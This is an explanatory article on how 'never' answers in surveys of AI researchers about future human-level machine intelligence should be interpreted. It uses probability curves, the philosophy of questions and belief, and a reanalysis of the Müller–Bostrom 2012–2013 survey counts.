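# What AI experts mean when they answer "never" in surveys about future AI

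## How AI surveys ask for dates and what a "never" answer records

Estimates of when machines will match human abilities often come from surveys of AI researchers. Such surveys go back at least to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent an online form to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked for the years by which respondents would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. For each probability, respondents either picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

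Of the 170 people who replied, 28 ticked "never" in the 90% row. Taken literally, the tick means only that there is no year by which they would give HLMI a 90% chance of existing, not that they think machines will never do most human jobs. Somebody who thinks HLMI is quite likely may still have to tick "never" in that row to answer honestly.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" ticks out of their averages, so a reader who wants to know what the whole group believed must first decide what the ticks meant. Later reports also repeat survey dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, lists among its key findings that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Some people in that survey had typed "never" where the form required a number, and the analysts had to convert the word into one.

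### Three ways to ask for a date

Müller and Bostrom used a fixed-probability question, in which the surveyor sets the probability and the respondent supplies the date. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, also uses this format (the 2024 results are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes the question "How many years until you expect: a 90% probability of HLMI existing?", with matching questions for 10% and 50%. Its definition of HLMI is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents enter a number of years in an empty field, and there is no "never" box.

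A fixed-year question works the other way round. The surveyor sets the date and the respondent supplies a probability. The 2022 questionnaire has one of these too: "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", then the same for 20 years and for 40. AI Impacts used both formats again in 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain that they assigned respondents to one or the other at random, half to each, because the format was known to shift the answers. (Most of their other fixed-year items stop at 50 years. The 40 in the HLMI item began as a mistake in an earlier round, and they kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

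The oldest-looking format is a plain list of periods. In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference whose guests included all the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on AI. The organisers put multiple-choice questions to the audience, who voted on wireless devices. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and the options were:

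- within 10 years
- between 11 and 25 years
- between 26 and 50 years
- more than 50 years
- never

Each person had one vote, and 50 of the 123 voters chose "never". No probability appears anywhere in the question.

### The curve behind the answers

It helps to picture what a respondent would have to know in order to answer any of these questions well. Write F(t) for the probability that a person gives to the event having happened by year t. Plotted against time, F(t) is that person's cumulative probability curve. It can rise or stay level, but it can't fall, because whatever has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2060. (Real respondents do slip on this. Grace and colleagues found 196 people whose probabilities went down as the dates got later, and treated those answers as errors.)

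A person who is certain that the event will come some day has a curve that climbs towards 100%, however slowly. A person with doubts has a curve that flattens out lower down. Call the level at which it flattens L. This is the person's probability that the event happens at all, at any date, and so:

probability of never = 1 − L

Some recent figures can give the curve a realistic shape. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100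 that such a system exists, and the year in which they would expect this if it happens. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 80%. The experts' median year, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

Now imagine a researcher, Maria, whose own answers match those medians. To keep the example simple, suppose she treats the panel's agreement as the arrival of AGI, and also believes that if AGI has not come by 2100 it never will. (That last belief is an invention for the example, since the panel's question stopped at 2100.) Her dates all assume that AGI arrives, which she thinks only 80% likely, so each point on her curve is 80% of the conditional figure:

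- F(2039) = 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- F(2050) = 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- F(2065) = 0.8 × 75% = 60%
- F(2100) = 0.8 × 100% = 80%

Maria's curve starts near zero in 2026, at the left edge of the chart, and climbs at a fairly even pace until the 2060s. It then rises more slowly to 80% in 2100 and stays flat after that, however far the chart extends. The gap of 20 percentage points between the flat part and the top of the chart is her probability of never.

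### Reading "never" row by row

If a survey asks Maria a fixed-probability question about AGI with the Müller–Bostrom boxes, she has to find the years in which her curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. It reaches 10% some time before 2039 and, if it is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. It never rises above 80%, so any year she gave for the 90% row, even the year 5000, would be a false answer. She should tick "never" for that row, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive.

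The rule is general. In a row with probability q, the respondent looks for the earliest year in which F(t) is at least q. If L is below q there is no such year, and "never" is the correct answer. So a "never" in the 90% row means only that the person puts the chance of the event ever happening below 90%. In the 50% row it means a chance below 50%, and in the 10% row a chance below 10%. (A curve that creeps up towards exactly 90% without touching it would also earn a "never", but nobody answers a survey with that much precision.)

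The rows also depend on one another. A curve that never reaches 10% cannot reach 50% or 90% either, so a consistent respondent who ticks "never" in one row ticks it in every row with a higher probability. That leaves four possible patterns:

| 10% row | 50% row | 90% row | Chance that it ever happens | Probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| year | year | year | 90% or more | 10% or less |
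| year | year | never | at least 50%, below 90% | above 10%, up to 50% |
| year | never | never | at least 10%, below 50% | above 50%, up to 90% |
| never | never | never | below 10% | above 90% |

Maria's answers put her in the second line of the table. The 90% row alone could not have placed her there, because a tick in that row covers everyone from a person who thinks such AI has an 89% chance of ever arriving to a person who thinks it impossible. The 50% and 10% rows separate the two. The table also shows that a person who gave a year in all three rows may still have doubts, since those answers are compatible with a probability of never as high as 10%.

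The last year on the Müller–Bostrom form's menu was 5000, so strictly speaking a "never" also covers the year 6000, though it is hard to believe that many respondents had such a date in mind. More importantly, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a nuclear war to end AI research should therefore leave the war out of the answer, and the form can record only the probability of "never" in a world where research continues. The 2022 questionnaire has the same instruction for HLMI.

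This interpretation assumes that respondents read each row literally and answer consistently. Grace and colleagues assumed the same when they cleaned their data. They took a typed "never" or "infinity" to mean that the probability would not reach the stated level, or would reach it only infinitely far in the future. They replaced the word with 100,000,000 years, and the exact size of that number did not affect their analysis. Arithmetic can't show whether the people who typed the word had such a precise meaning in mind.

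### Where the other formats lose the probability

The AI@50 list gave voters no stated probability to aim at, so nobody can work backwards from a tick to a probability in this way. Each voter had to reduce a whole probability curve to one option, and there is more than one sensible way to do that.

Voters may choose "never" for different reasons, which the vote count does not distinguish. Some may look for the period in which their cumulative probability for the event passes 50%. They will choose "never" only if they put the chance of the event below 50%, as in the 50% row of a fixed-probability question. Others may choose whichever of the five options seems most likely to them. For example, a voter who gives "never" 30% and each of the four periods 17.5% would choose "never" despite thinking the event is 70% likely to happen. Still others may reserve "never" for things they regard as practically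 impossible.

Maria would almost certainly not choose "never" from such a list. Her probability passes 50% in the late 2050s, which falls in "between 26 and 50 years", counting from 2026. "Never" can at best tie for her most likely option, because the four periods share the other 80% and at least one of them must hold 20% or more. With the same beliefs, she therefore counts as a "never" in the 90% row of one survey and as an ordinary forecast in the other. The two surveys' percentages of "never" can't be compared as if they measured the same opinion.

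The fixed-year question has no place for "never". Asked in 2026 about the next 10, 20 and 40 years, Maria would enter roughly 15%, 33% and 60% (drawing straight lines between the points of her curve). The remaining 40% combines a 20% chance that AGI will come more than 40 years from now with a 20% chance that it will never come, but the form has no field for separating them. A colleague who gives "never" a probability of zero, but thinks AGI could take until 2200, might enter the same three numbers.

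A fixed-year answer limits how high a respondent's probability of "never" can be. Someone who gives a 60% chance of HLMI within 40 years can give at most a 40% chance that it never arrives. But this limit is of little use for the respondents of most interest, those who enter 0% for all three time frames. They may think HLMI is impossible, or they may expect it in 60 years.

Analysts then fill in the missing part of the curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that they first fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and took the mean of the resulting curves, which gave the 2047 date for HLMI. Gamma distributions are a flexible family of curves for waiting times, and every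 curve in the family approaches 100% over time. The analysis would therefore turn Maria's three fixed-year answers into a forecast that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, which she does not believe and did not enter.

A surveyor can ask directly for the probability of "never." In the questionnaire for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems will ever have experiences of their own, respondents enter the percentage chance that such a system will never exist. A respondent like Maria would enter 20.

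## What a respondent may mean by "never"

Maria's "never" in the 90% row follows from her probabilities. Other people may tick the same box without having worked out a probability, and the surveyor can't tell their answers from hers. One person may find the survey silly, while another may expect machines to do most human jobs in about 300 years and think that too far off to matter.

A "never" in reply to a question about HLMI (here in Müller and Bostrom's sense, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human) can have at least six meanings:

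- A considered "never" reports a belief, reached by reflection, that the event is very unlikely ever to happen.
- In concept rejection, the respondent uses "never" to say that the milestone, as described, is confused or not a real thing.
- A protest answer objects to the question or the survey and does not report a belief about the event.
- In a refusal to guess, the respondent has no estimate, or thinks that nobody could justify one.
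- An emphatic "never" is a loose way of saying "not for a very long time".
- "Never" can also express a wish that nobody should build the thing.

People who give a considered "never" may believe HLMI is impossible in principle. Or they may think it's possible but expect nobody will ever build it, perhaps because of the cost or a permanent ban.

An emphatic "never" is also a forecast, but of a late date. The other four meanings give neither a date nor a probability.

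### Why a "when" question invites "never"

Most questions take something for granted. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" assumes that there was a meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses this example to explain terms from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, who say that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "There was a quorum" and "there was no quorum" are both direct answers, even though one must be false. "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition, and most theorists don't count it as a direct answer.

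The question "When will HLMI exist?" assumes that HLMI will exist at some time, so its direct answers are dates. People who think HLMI will never exist can't honestly pick a date, and "never" is the shortest way to reject the assumption.

The linguists Eilam and Lai argue in *Sorting Out the Implications of Questions* that "when" questions presuppose that the event happened, while "who" questions only suggest it. "No one" is a normal reply to "Who bought the book?" because the listener can cancel the suggestion without awkwardness, but "Never" is an odd reply to "When did John buy that book?" because the person asking has treated it as settled that John bought it. Their example is about the past, but questions about the future seem to work in much the same way. For example, "Never" sounds like a joke or a rebuke in reply to "When will you finish the report?"

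Adding "if anything" or "if ever" to a question removes the presupposition. In one of Eilam and Lai's examples, "What, if anything, should I buy at the store?", the added words leave open whether there is anything to buy. "When, if ever, will HLMI exist?" likewise leaves open whether there is a date to give. A box marked "never" beside the list of years probably has a similar effect, and it makes "never" as direct an answer as 2050. The people who typed "never" into Grace and colleagues' number field had to go against the form, so their answer looks more deliberate than a ticked box. Its meaning is no clearer, though, since a protester would type the word just as readily.

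A respondent who answers "never" can be both correcting the question and making a sincere forecast. "HLMI will never exist" denies the question's assumption that HLMI will exist, and it is also a claim about the future that could turn out to be false. Maria's "never" corrects a narrower assumption, that there is a year by which her probability reaches 90%. Respondents who object instead to the concept of HLMI, or to the idea that anyone could know the answer, often have no other box to tick.

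### Rejecting the concept

A respondent who gives a considered "never" rejects the question of when something will happen because they believe it won't. The philosopher Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, describes the same response to the question "How do bananas fly?" We reject that question, rather than being undecided about it, because we deny that bananas fly.

Rosa argues that people can reject yes-or-no questions too. His example is whether Alice, from *Alice in Wonderland*, likes porridge. The book contains nothing about this, so in Rosa's view there is no fact of the matter, and neither "yes" nor "no" is true. By contrast, there is a fact about whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge, but Rosa doesn't know it. On his account, anyone who rejects a question treats it as if it had no true direct answer.

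This suggests that a survey could separate concept rejection from a considered "never" by asking whether HLMI will ever exist and offering a third answer besides "yes" and "no", such as "the question makes no sense". A respondent with a considered "never" will answer "no". A respondent who rejects the concept will choose the third answer, because they think the phrase doesn't describe anything that could exist or fail to exist. Without the third answer, both will probably choose "no".

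Some respondents may reject the concept because they believe it rests on a category mistake. Magidor (2025), in *Category Mistakes*, gives the examples "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast". These sentences are odd in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is merely false. Some respondents may find "the machine is intelligent" odd in the same way, perhaps because they think that only living things can be intelligent. They can say "a machine will never be intelligent", just as one might say that the number two will never be blue, without predicting what engineers will achieve.

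A respondent may also answer "never" because "human level" is vague. Rosa gives the example of Jack, who has so little hair that he is borderline bald, and there may be no fact about whether he is bald. Similarly, if machines catch up with people in one profession after another over 40 years, there may be no fact about the year in which they reached "human level". Someone who objects to the question for this reason may still expect machines to do all the work eventually. If that person ticks "never", anyone who reads the answer as a forecast will take them to believe the opposite of what they do.

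People can also reject a question about the future because they think the future is still open. Rosa's example is whether there will be a third world war. A respondent could reject a question about HLMI for the same reason, because whether it arrives depends on choices that nobody has made yet. Such a respondent would be objecting to forecasting rather than to the concept of HLMI, and would come close to refusing to guess.

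### Protest answers and wishes

Some researchers may tick "never" as a protest, because they think surveys about AI dates feed hype or because they distrust the people running them. Philosophers of language distinguish what a question means from the act of asking it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they usually follow John Searle in treating the act as a kind of request. People can refuse a request for reasons unrelated to the meaning of its words. Economists face a similar problem when people who object to a survey say that they would pay nothing for a public good. A protester might privately expect HLMI by 2045, so a protest answer is not evidence about the date in either direction.

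A wish is harder to separate from a forecast, because English uses "will never" for both. "We will never sell this house" is as much a promise as a prediction. A respondent who is appalled by the idea of machines replacing workers may treat the "never" box as a vote against building them. But a wish can also change what people believe. Someone who dreads HLMI may come to think that it won't happen, and then "never" reports a real belief, even if a badly supported one. And people who expect governments to share their horror and ban such machines for good are giving a considered "never", with a reason behind it. (Müller and Bostrom's instruction to leave major disruptions out of account did not mention bans, so a respondent would have to decide whether a ban counted.)

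### Having no estimate

People who refuse to guess are in the state philosophers call suspended judgment. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that this is more than the absence of a belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but it would be strange to say they had suspended judgment. Even thinking about the question is not enough. Friedman imagines two readers who start to wonder whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One sees that he has no evidence and settles on having no opinion. The other has to deal with a plumber and forgets the question. Neither has a belief about the trial, but only the first has suspended judgment.

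People who leave a survey question blank differ in the same way. Some have thought about HLMI and concluded that they can't tell, while others were interrupted.

Suspending judgment doesn't require much knowledge of the possible answers either. In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, Friedman (2024) uses the example of what the Earth's core is made of. People who have never heard of sulphur can't consider the answer "sulphur", but they can still suspend judgment about the question because they understand it. Similarly, researchers can understand the question "When will HLMI exist?" and have no opinion on it, without any idea how engineers might build it. In *Suspending is believing*, Thomas Raleigh offers a rival theory on which suspending judgment involves a belief, roughly that one cannot yet tell. On either theory, refusing to guess is not the same as believing that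 HLMI will not exist.

Such people should not be entered as 50%, even though they lean neither way. Del Rio (2022) explains why in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*. In a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets, your credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that your ticket will win should be slightly above 50%, yet it seems right to suspend judgment about whether it will.

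Del Rio accepts Friedman's argument that if suspended judgment were a band of probabilities around 50%, the band would have to stretch almost from 0 to 100%. To illustrate Friedman's reasoning with an invented example, suppose that HLMI needs ten unrelated breakthroughs and that a researcher has no evidence about any of them. The researcher suspends judgment on each one and, if pressed for a number, gives 50%. The probability that all ten happen is then 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and the probability that at least one happens is about 99.9%. Yet the researcher has no more evidence about "all ten" or "at least one" than about any single breakthrough, so it still seems reasonable to suspend judgment on both. A survey that required a number for HLMI would record 0.1% and make an undecided person look like a firm sceptic.

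Friedman goes further and argues that people may sometimes suspend judgment even where their credence has to be exactly zero. Del Rio disputes this in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, arguing that she relies on two different notions of rationality. But both allow that someone with no opinion can have a very low credence, so a near-zero probability in a survey doesn't by itself show that the respondent disbelieves the claim.

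Some philosophers represent a lack of evidence with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A respondent might put the chance that HLMI ever exists between 30% and 80%. In the 50% row of the Müller–Bostrom form, the respondent would enter a year if the chance were 80% and "never" if it were 30%, so neither answer is right for the whole range. For people with no idea, the range would presumably run from 0 to 100%. Del Rio objects that treating suspended judgment this way would rule out comparisons that people can plainly make. For example, a person with no idea about HLMI can still be more confident that it will exist by 2200 than by 2100, although both ranges run from 0 to 100%.

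### "Never" as an exaggeration

In conversation, "you never call" usually means that you don't call enough. In a 1986 study, the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz called words like *never*, *always*, *everyone* and *nothing* "extreme case formulations". According to the encyclopedia entry *Extreme‐Case Formulations*, speakers use them, among other things, to back up complaints and to defend what they have said when someone challenges it. The linguist Norrick classes them as a kind of hyperbole. Someone who ticks "never" in a survey can't soften the claim afterwards, as a speaker can ("well, hardly ever").

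Experiments have shown how listeners recognise an exaggeration. In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) had people read about a buyer who says, for example, "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars", and rate how likely various real prices were. The less plausible the stated price was for that kind of item, the more readily people took it as an exaggeration. In a second experiment, participants learned both the real price and the buyer's claim. They were more likely to conclude that the buyer felt overcharged when the claim was higher than the real price. The researchers also built a mathematical model of a listener who works out what fact or feeling the speaker is trying to convey. Its predictions about prices closely matched people's interpretations, with a correlation of 0.968.

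If people interpret "never" as they would a claim that a kettle cost a thousand dollars, their reading will depend on what they already believe about AI. An analyst who is sure that HLMI will arrive by 2100 will find a literal "never" implausible and treat it as exaggeration. A more doubtful analyst will take the same answer literally. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct survey results by discounting exaggerated answers, because the analyst's own forecast would influence the correction.

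Kao and colleagues tested how people interpret prices, so their results don't show how often experts exaggerate on questionnaires. Such exaggeration may be uncommon, because a respondent who meant "not for a very long time" could have chosen "more than 50 years" on the AI@50 list, or the year 5000 on the Müller–Bostrom form. Anyone who chose "never" instead either meant it or wanted to be emphatic. Emphasis is a fairly common reason to exaggerate in speech. It came second, after clarifying, when hundreds of English speakers ranked the uses of hyperbole in a study described in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*.

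### Four follow-up questions

Suppose that a surveyor could go back to everyone who answered "never" and try four things:

- redefine the milestone in observable terms, for instance as a machine that employers can hire for most professions and that does as well as a typical human in blind trials
- offer "don't know" as an answer
- ask for the probability that HLMI will exist by 2200
- offer, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if HLMI exists by 2200

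If respondents trust the bookmaker and are happy for their heirs to collect, the ticket is a good buy for anyone who puts the probability above 1%, since 1% of $100 is $1.

| Meaning of "never" | Milestone redefined | "Don't know" offered | Probability by 2200 | $1 ticket paying $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered "never" | still "never" | keeps "never" | zero or close to it | declines |
| Concept rejection | may well give a year | keeps "never", or asks for a "makes no sense" option | no number for the old wording, an ordinary one for the new | declines under the old wording, may buy under the new |
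| Protest answer | protests again, unless the wording was the grievance | keeps "never" or leaves a blank | a blank or a defiant zero | refuses to take part |
| Refusal to guess | still has no estimate | switches to "don't know" | a blank or a very wide range | no predictable response |
| Emphatic "never" | gives a late date if pressed | keeps "never" or gives a late date | low, but higher for later years | buys if the figure is above 1% |
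| Wish | still "never", if the new version is just as unwelcome | keeps "never" | possibly a high number, once the forecast is separate from the wish | may refuse on principle |

The entries follow from the definitions, but real respondents won't fit them so neatly. Offering "don't know" should work best with respondents who refuse to guess, and a new definition should work best for revealing those who reject the concept. Protesters are the hardest to identify because they may answer every follow-up in protest too. Researchers can do little except ask them for their reasons.

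The bet doesn't settle what a respondent believes. Del Rio believes it is 5:26 pm but says he would not bet his life on it to win a penny, so declining a bet does not prove doubt. A dollar is a much smaller stake, but some people dislike gambling whatever the stake. Buying the ticket doesn't prove that the original "never" was insincere either. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they were not. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that such people have the belief or that they lack it. Researchers who say "never" and then buy the ticket may be in a similar position.

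### Two hard cases

Tomas, an imaginary respondent, is convinced that no machine will ever be conscious, but he thinks machines might well do every human job, possibly within his lifetime. He believes real intelligence requires consciousness, so when he sees "high-level machine intelligence" on the Müller–Bostrom form, he ticks "never" in all three rows.

Taken literally, Tomas's ticks mean that he puts the chance that HLMI will ever exist below 10%. But the form defines HLMI by what machines can do in human professions and does not mention consciousness, so by that definition he should have given at least one year. He has reported a considered "never" about conscious machines, which is a different event. As an answer about HLMI, it is closest to concept rejection, because he does not accept that the thing described would be intelligence. The follow-up questions would quickly show this, since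 Tomas will give a year and buy the ticket once the surveyor talks only about jobs and blind trials. His "never" should not count as evidence that machines will fail to do human work.

Tomas's answer to the AI@50 question, about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, would be harder to judge. If he counts consciousness as an aspect of human intelligence, "never" may be a relevant and sincere answer, unless he thinks a simulation only has to behave like the original. Whether his "never" is relevant can therefore vary between surveys even when his beliefs stay the same.

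Ingrid, also imaginary, puts the chance that HLMI will ever exist at one in a thousand. The AI@50 list doesn't include that option, so she ticks "never" as the closest one. It is unclear whether she means that HLMI will not happen or only that it probably won't.

Del Rio thinks it reasonable to believe that ticket 635,782 will lose a fair raffle with a million tickets, although it has a real chance of winning. Some philosophers disagree, holding that statistics alone never justify an outright belief of this kind. If Del Rio is right, Ingrid can likewise believe that HLMI will not happen while giving it one chance in a thousand. Kao and colleagues found that people interpret round numbers such as 1,000 less exactly than numbers such as 1,001, and in ordinary speech Ingrid's considered "never" is a similar, slight rounding of 0.1%. An emphatic "never" from somebody who expects HLMI in 300 years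 is much less accurate, because that person does expect it to happen.

On the Müller–Bostrom form, "never" is the correct answer for Ingrid in all three rows, without any rounding, because one in a thousand is below 10%. A bet at long enough odds could still distinguish her from people who think HLMI is strictly impossible. The ticket that pays $100 is worth at most 10 cents to her, so she will decline it. If she thinks HLMI would come by 2200 or not at all, a ticket that pays $10,000 is worth $10 to her, and she should buy it for a dollar. People who are certain that HLMI is impossible should turn down both tickets.

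### Several meanings in one answer

A respondent may mean more than one of these things at once. A researcher might think both that "human-level" is a muddled idea and that nobody will build anything that deserves the name. A surveyor who noticed only the objection to the concept would classify the answer as concept rejection and expect the researcher to give a year if the definition were clearer, but the researcher would still answer "never". One meaning can also lead to another. People who find a concept confused may get annoyed at having to put a date on it, and may be answering "never" in protest by the time they reach the 90% row.

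A respondent can also combine refusal and emphasis, as in "nobody can know, but certainly not in my lifetime". This person gives a probability close to zero for the next few decades and makes no forecast beyond that. Coding the answer as "never" would add a belief about the distant future that the person declined to give, while coding it as "don't know" would discard the near-term forecast. A follow-up question that allows only one reason would force the same choice, so the survey should let people tick several reasons and ask separately about the next 50 years.

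## The "never" answers in the Müller–Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents why they ticked "never". But their form had three "never" boxes, one for each probability, and comparing the number of ticks in each rules out some of the possible meanings for most of the people who used them.

### Who answered

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom approached four groups:

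| Group | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference that Müller organised in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group came from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. Most of them did technical work, and they firmly believed the field should return to its old goal of general intelligence. EETN is the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The TOP100 were the most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

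The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, so the sample leans towards people who already thought AGI was worth pursuing. Some critics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part.

The figure of 170 counts replies, and the number of people was probably a little smaller. Several people belonged to more than one group, and although they received the form only once, Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once for each group. This hardly affects the totals, but it could greatly affect the smallest counts, since two "never" answers to the same question might have come from one person.

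### Why the form avoided "human-level"

Müller and Bostrom worried that the wording of their questionnaire would put some people off. They thought "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that "generates resistance", and that existing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. So they used what they called a newly coined term, HLMI, and defined it by what it can do (most human professions, at least as well as a typical human).

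*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), which reported an earlier poll at an Oxford conference, had already used the initials HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence". The 2012 form was still titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", so respondents saw the unwanted phrase "artificial intelligence" before they reached the definition.

Even so, the definition gives people less reason to reject the concept. Someone who thinks that machines can't really understand anything can still say when a machine will do an accountant's job. But the word "most" is ambiguous, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. A respondent might expect machines to take over driving, selling and clerical work, which employ huge numbers of people, but never the hundreds of smaller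 professions on a census list. That respondent would give a date for HLMI under the second reading and answer "never" under the first.

### What the clicks add up to

On the form, the "never" boxes stood below a row labelled "Year reached". Müller and Bostrom report these clicks:

- 10% row: 2 (1.2%)
- 50% row: 7 (4.1%)
- 90% row: 28 (16.5%)

If everybody answered consistently, the 2 people in the 10% row are among the 7 in the 50% row, who are in turn among the 28 in the 90% row. Subtraction then gives the number of replies with each pattern:

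| "Never" ticked for | Replies | Share of 170 | Chance that HLMI ever exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 1.2% | below 10% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 2.9% | at least 10%, below 50% |
| 90% only | 21 | 12.4% | at least 50%, below 90% |
| no row | 142 | 83.5% | 90% or more |

The 16.5% of experts who answered "never" in the 90% row put the chance of HLMI ever arriving below 90%, which is different from saying it would never exist. Three-quarters of those 28 replies came from people who thought HLMI at least as likely as not to arrive some day. Seven replies, about 4%, put its chances below even, and only two put them below 10%. The 50% row therefore gives a better single figure for the share of experts who think HLMI won't happen.

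The subtraction assumes that respondents were consistent and filled in every row, but the published totals can't confirm either assumption. The totals rise from row to row, as they would if everyone were consistent, but a few inconsistent answers could also fit that pattern. In the extreme case, where nobody answered "never" in more than one row, 37 replies would contain a "never" instead of 28. The 142 replies in the last line are those without a "never", so they include anyone who left the question blank.

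### What the pattern says about meaning

People who reject the concept of HLMI, or who want to protest, have no reason to treat the three rows differently, so they would tick "never" in all of them. If HLMI is a confused idea, for example, no year fits any probability of it. If such people made up most of the "never" group, the three counts would be nearly equal, but they rise from 2 in the 10% row to 28 in the 90% row. At most two people can therefore have ticked "never" in every row, and at least 21 of the 28 who ticked it in the 90% row did not tick it in the 50% row.

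Most of these ticks look like Maria's, which followed from her probabilities. But some may come from people who never feel 90% sure of anything several decades away. Asked for the year by which they would see a 90% probability, they would truthfully tick "never" out of general caution about forecasting, even without any particular doubt about machines. The form does not distinguish them from people who see a specific obstacle. The label "Year reached" may also have misled a few into thinking that the "never" below it meant "never reached", although it is hard to see why they would then have left the 50% box empty.

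The 2011 poll gives some support to the row-by-row reading. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms with the same three probabilities, about a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". They instructed people to answer "never" if they believed the milestone would never be reached. Read strictly, this rules out "never" for someone who thinks the milestone is 80% likely. But Sandberg and Bostrom counted three forms that implied an eventual probability between 50% and 90%, so three people had apparently written "never" only for the highest probability, despite the instructions. They say two more forms implied that HLMI was impossible, though strictly the answers imply only a chance below 10%. These five forms make up 14% of the sample, close to the 16.5% in the later survey, but with only 35 forms the resemblance may be luck.

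People who read about the survey second-hand may not learn that anyone answered "never". AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* summarizes the response rates and median years for each group but omits the "never" answers.

### The people who said no method would work

Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute the most to HLMI, so that respondents would think about what building it involves before guessing when it would happen. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, which ranged from neural networks and faster hardware to methods still unknown. The last option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and 17.8% ticked it, or about 30 replies.

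This is very hard to reconcile with the answers to the next question. If no method will ever contribute to HLMI, nobody will build it, so the consistent answer to that question is "never" in all three rows. Only two replies gave that answer. Even if both came from people who had ticked "No method", at least 28 of the 30 who ticked it did not go on to say that HLMI had less than a 10% chance. The 50% row had 7 "never" clicks, so at least 23 of the 30 did not say there that HLMI was more likely than not to stay unbuilt.

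One explanation is that these people had doubts and found no better place to record them. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks, Tom Ziemke complains that the first question needed an option for people who doubt that the aim will ever be achieved. A doubter might well have chosen "No method" as the closest option. But any of the 23 who filled in the 50% row gave a year there, and so rated HLMI at least as likely as not. "No method" would be a strong answer for people with such mild doubts. Doubters should also have given later dates than other people, but Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they predicted.

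Some respondents may also have chosen the most dismissive option in protest, especially since the invitation to the TOP100 urged people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But it would be odd for a protester to then choose a year from the menu in the next question, so protest explains the mismatch only if the protesters left the dates blank.

People who had just said that no method will ever contribute may also have left the dates blank because they felt they had already answered the question of when. On the printed copy of the form, only the anti-spam field is marked as compulsory, so the website probably accepted replies with no dates. If the 23 left all three rows empty, the 142 replies in the last line of the table above would shrink to 119, and the number of people who thought HLMI practically impossible could be about 30 instead of 2.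 Müller and Bostrom don't say how many people skipped the question. Respondents seem to have skipped very little elsewhere, though choosing a discipline is much easier than estimating dates for HLMI. The counts for academic discipline add up to exactly 170, and nearly all the percentages for research approaches fit a total of 169.

Another finding counts against the 30 being sincere disbelievers, with or without blanks. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups in their choice of approaches, except for whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which was popular with the AGI group and got no ticks from the TOP100. If nobody in the AGI group had ticked "No method", all 30 ticks would have come from the other three groups and made up nearly a third of their replies. A difference that large should have been significant. So it seems that some people who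 attended a conference on building general intelligence ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to it.

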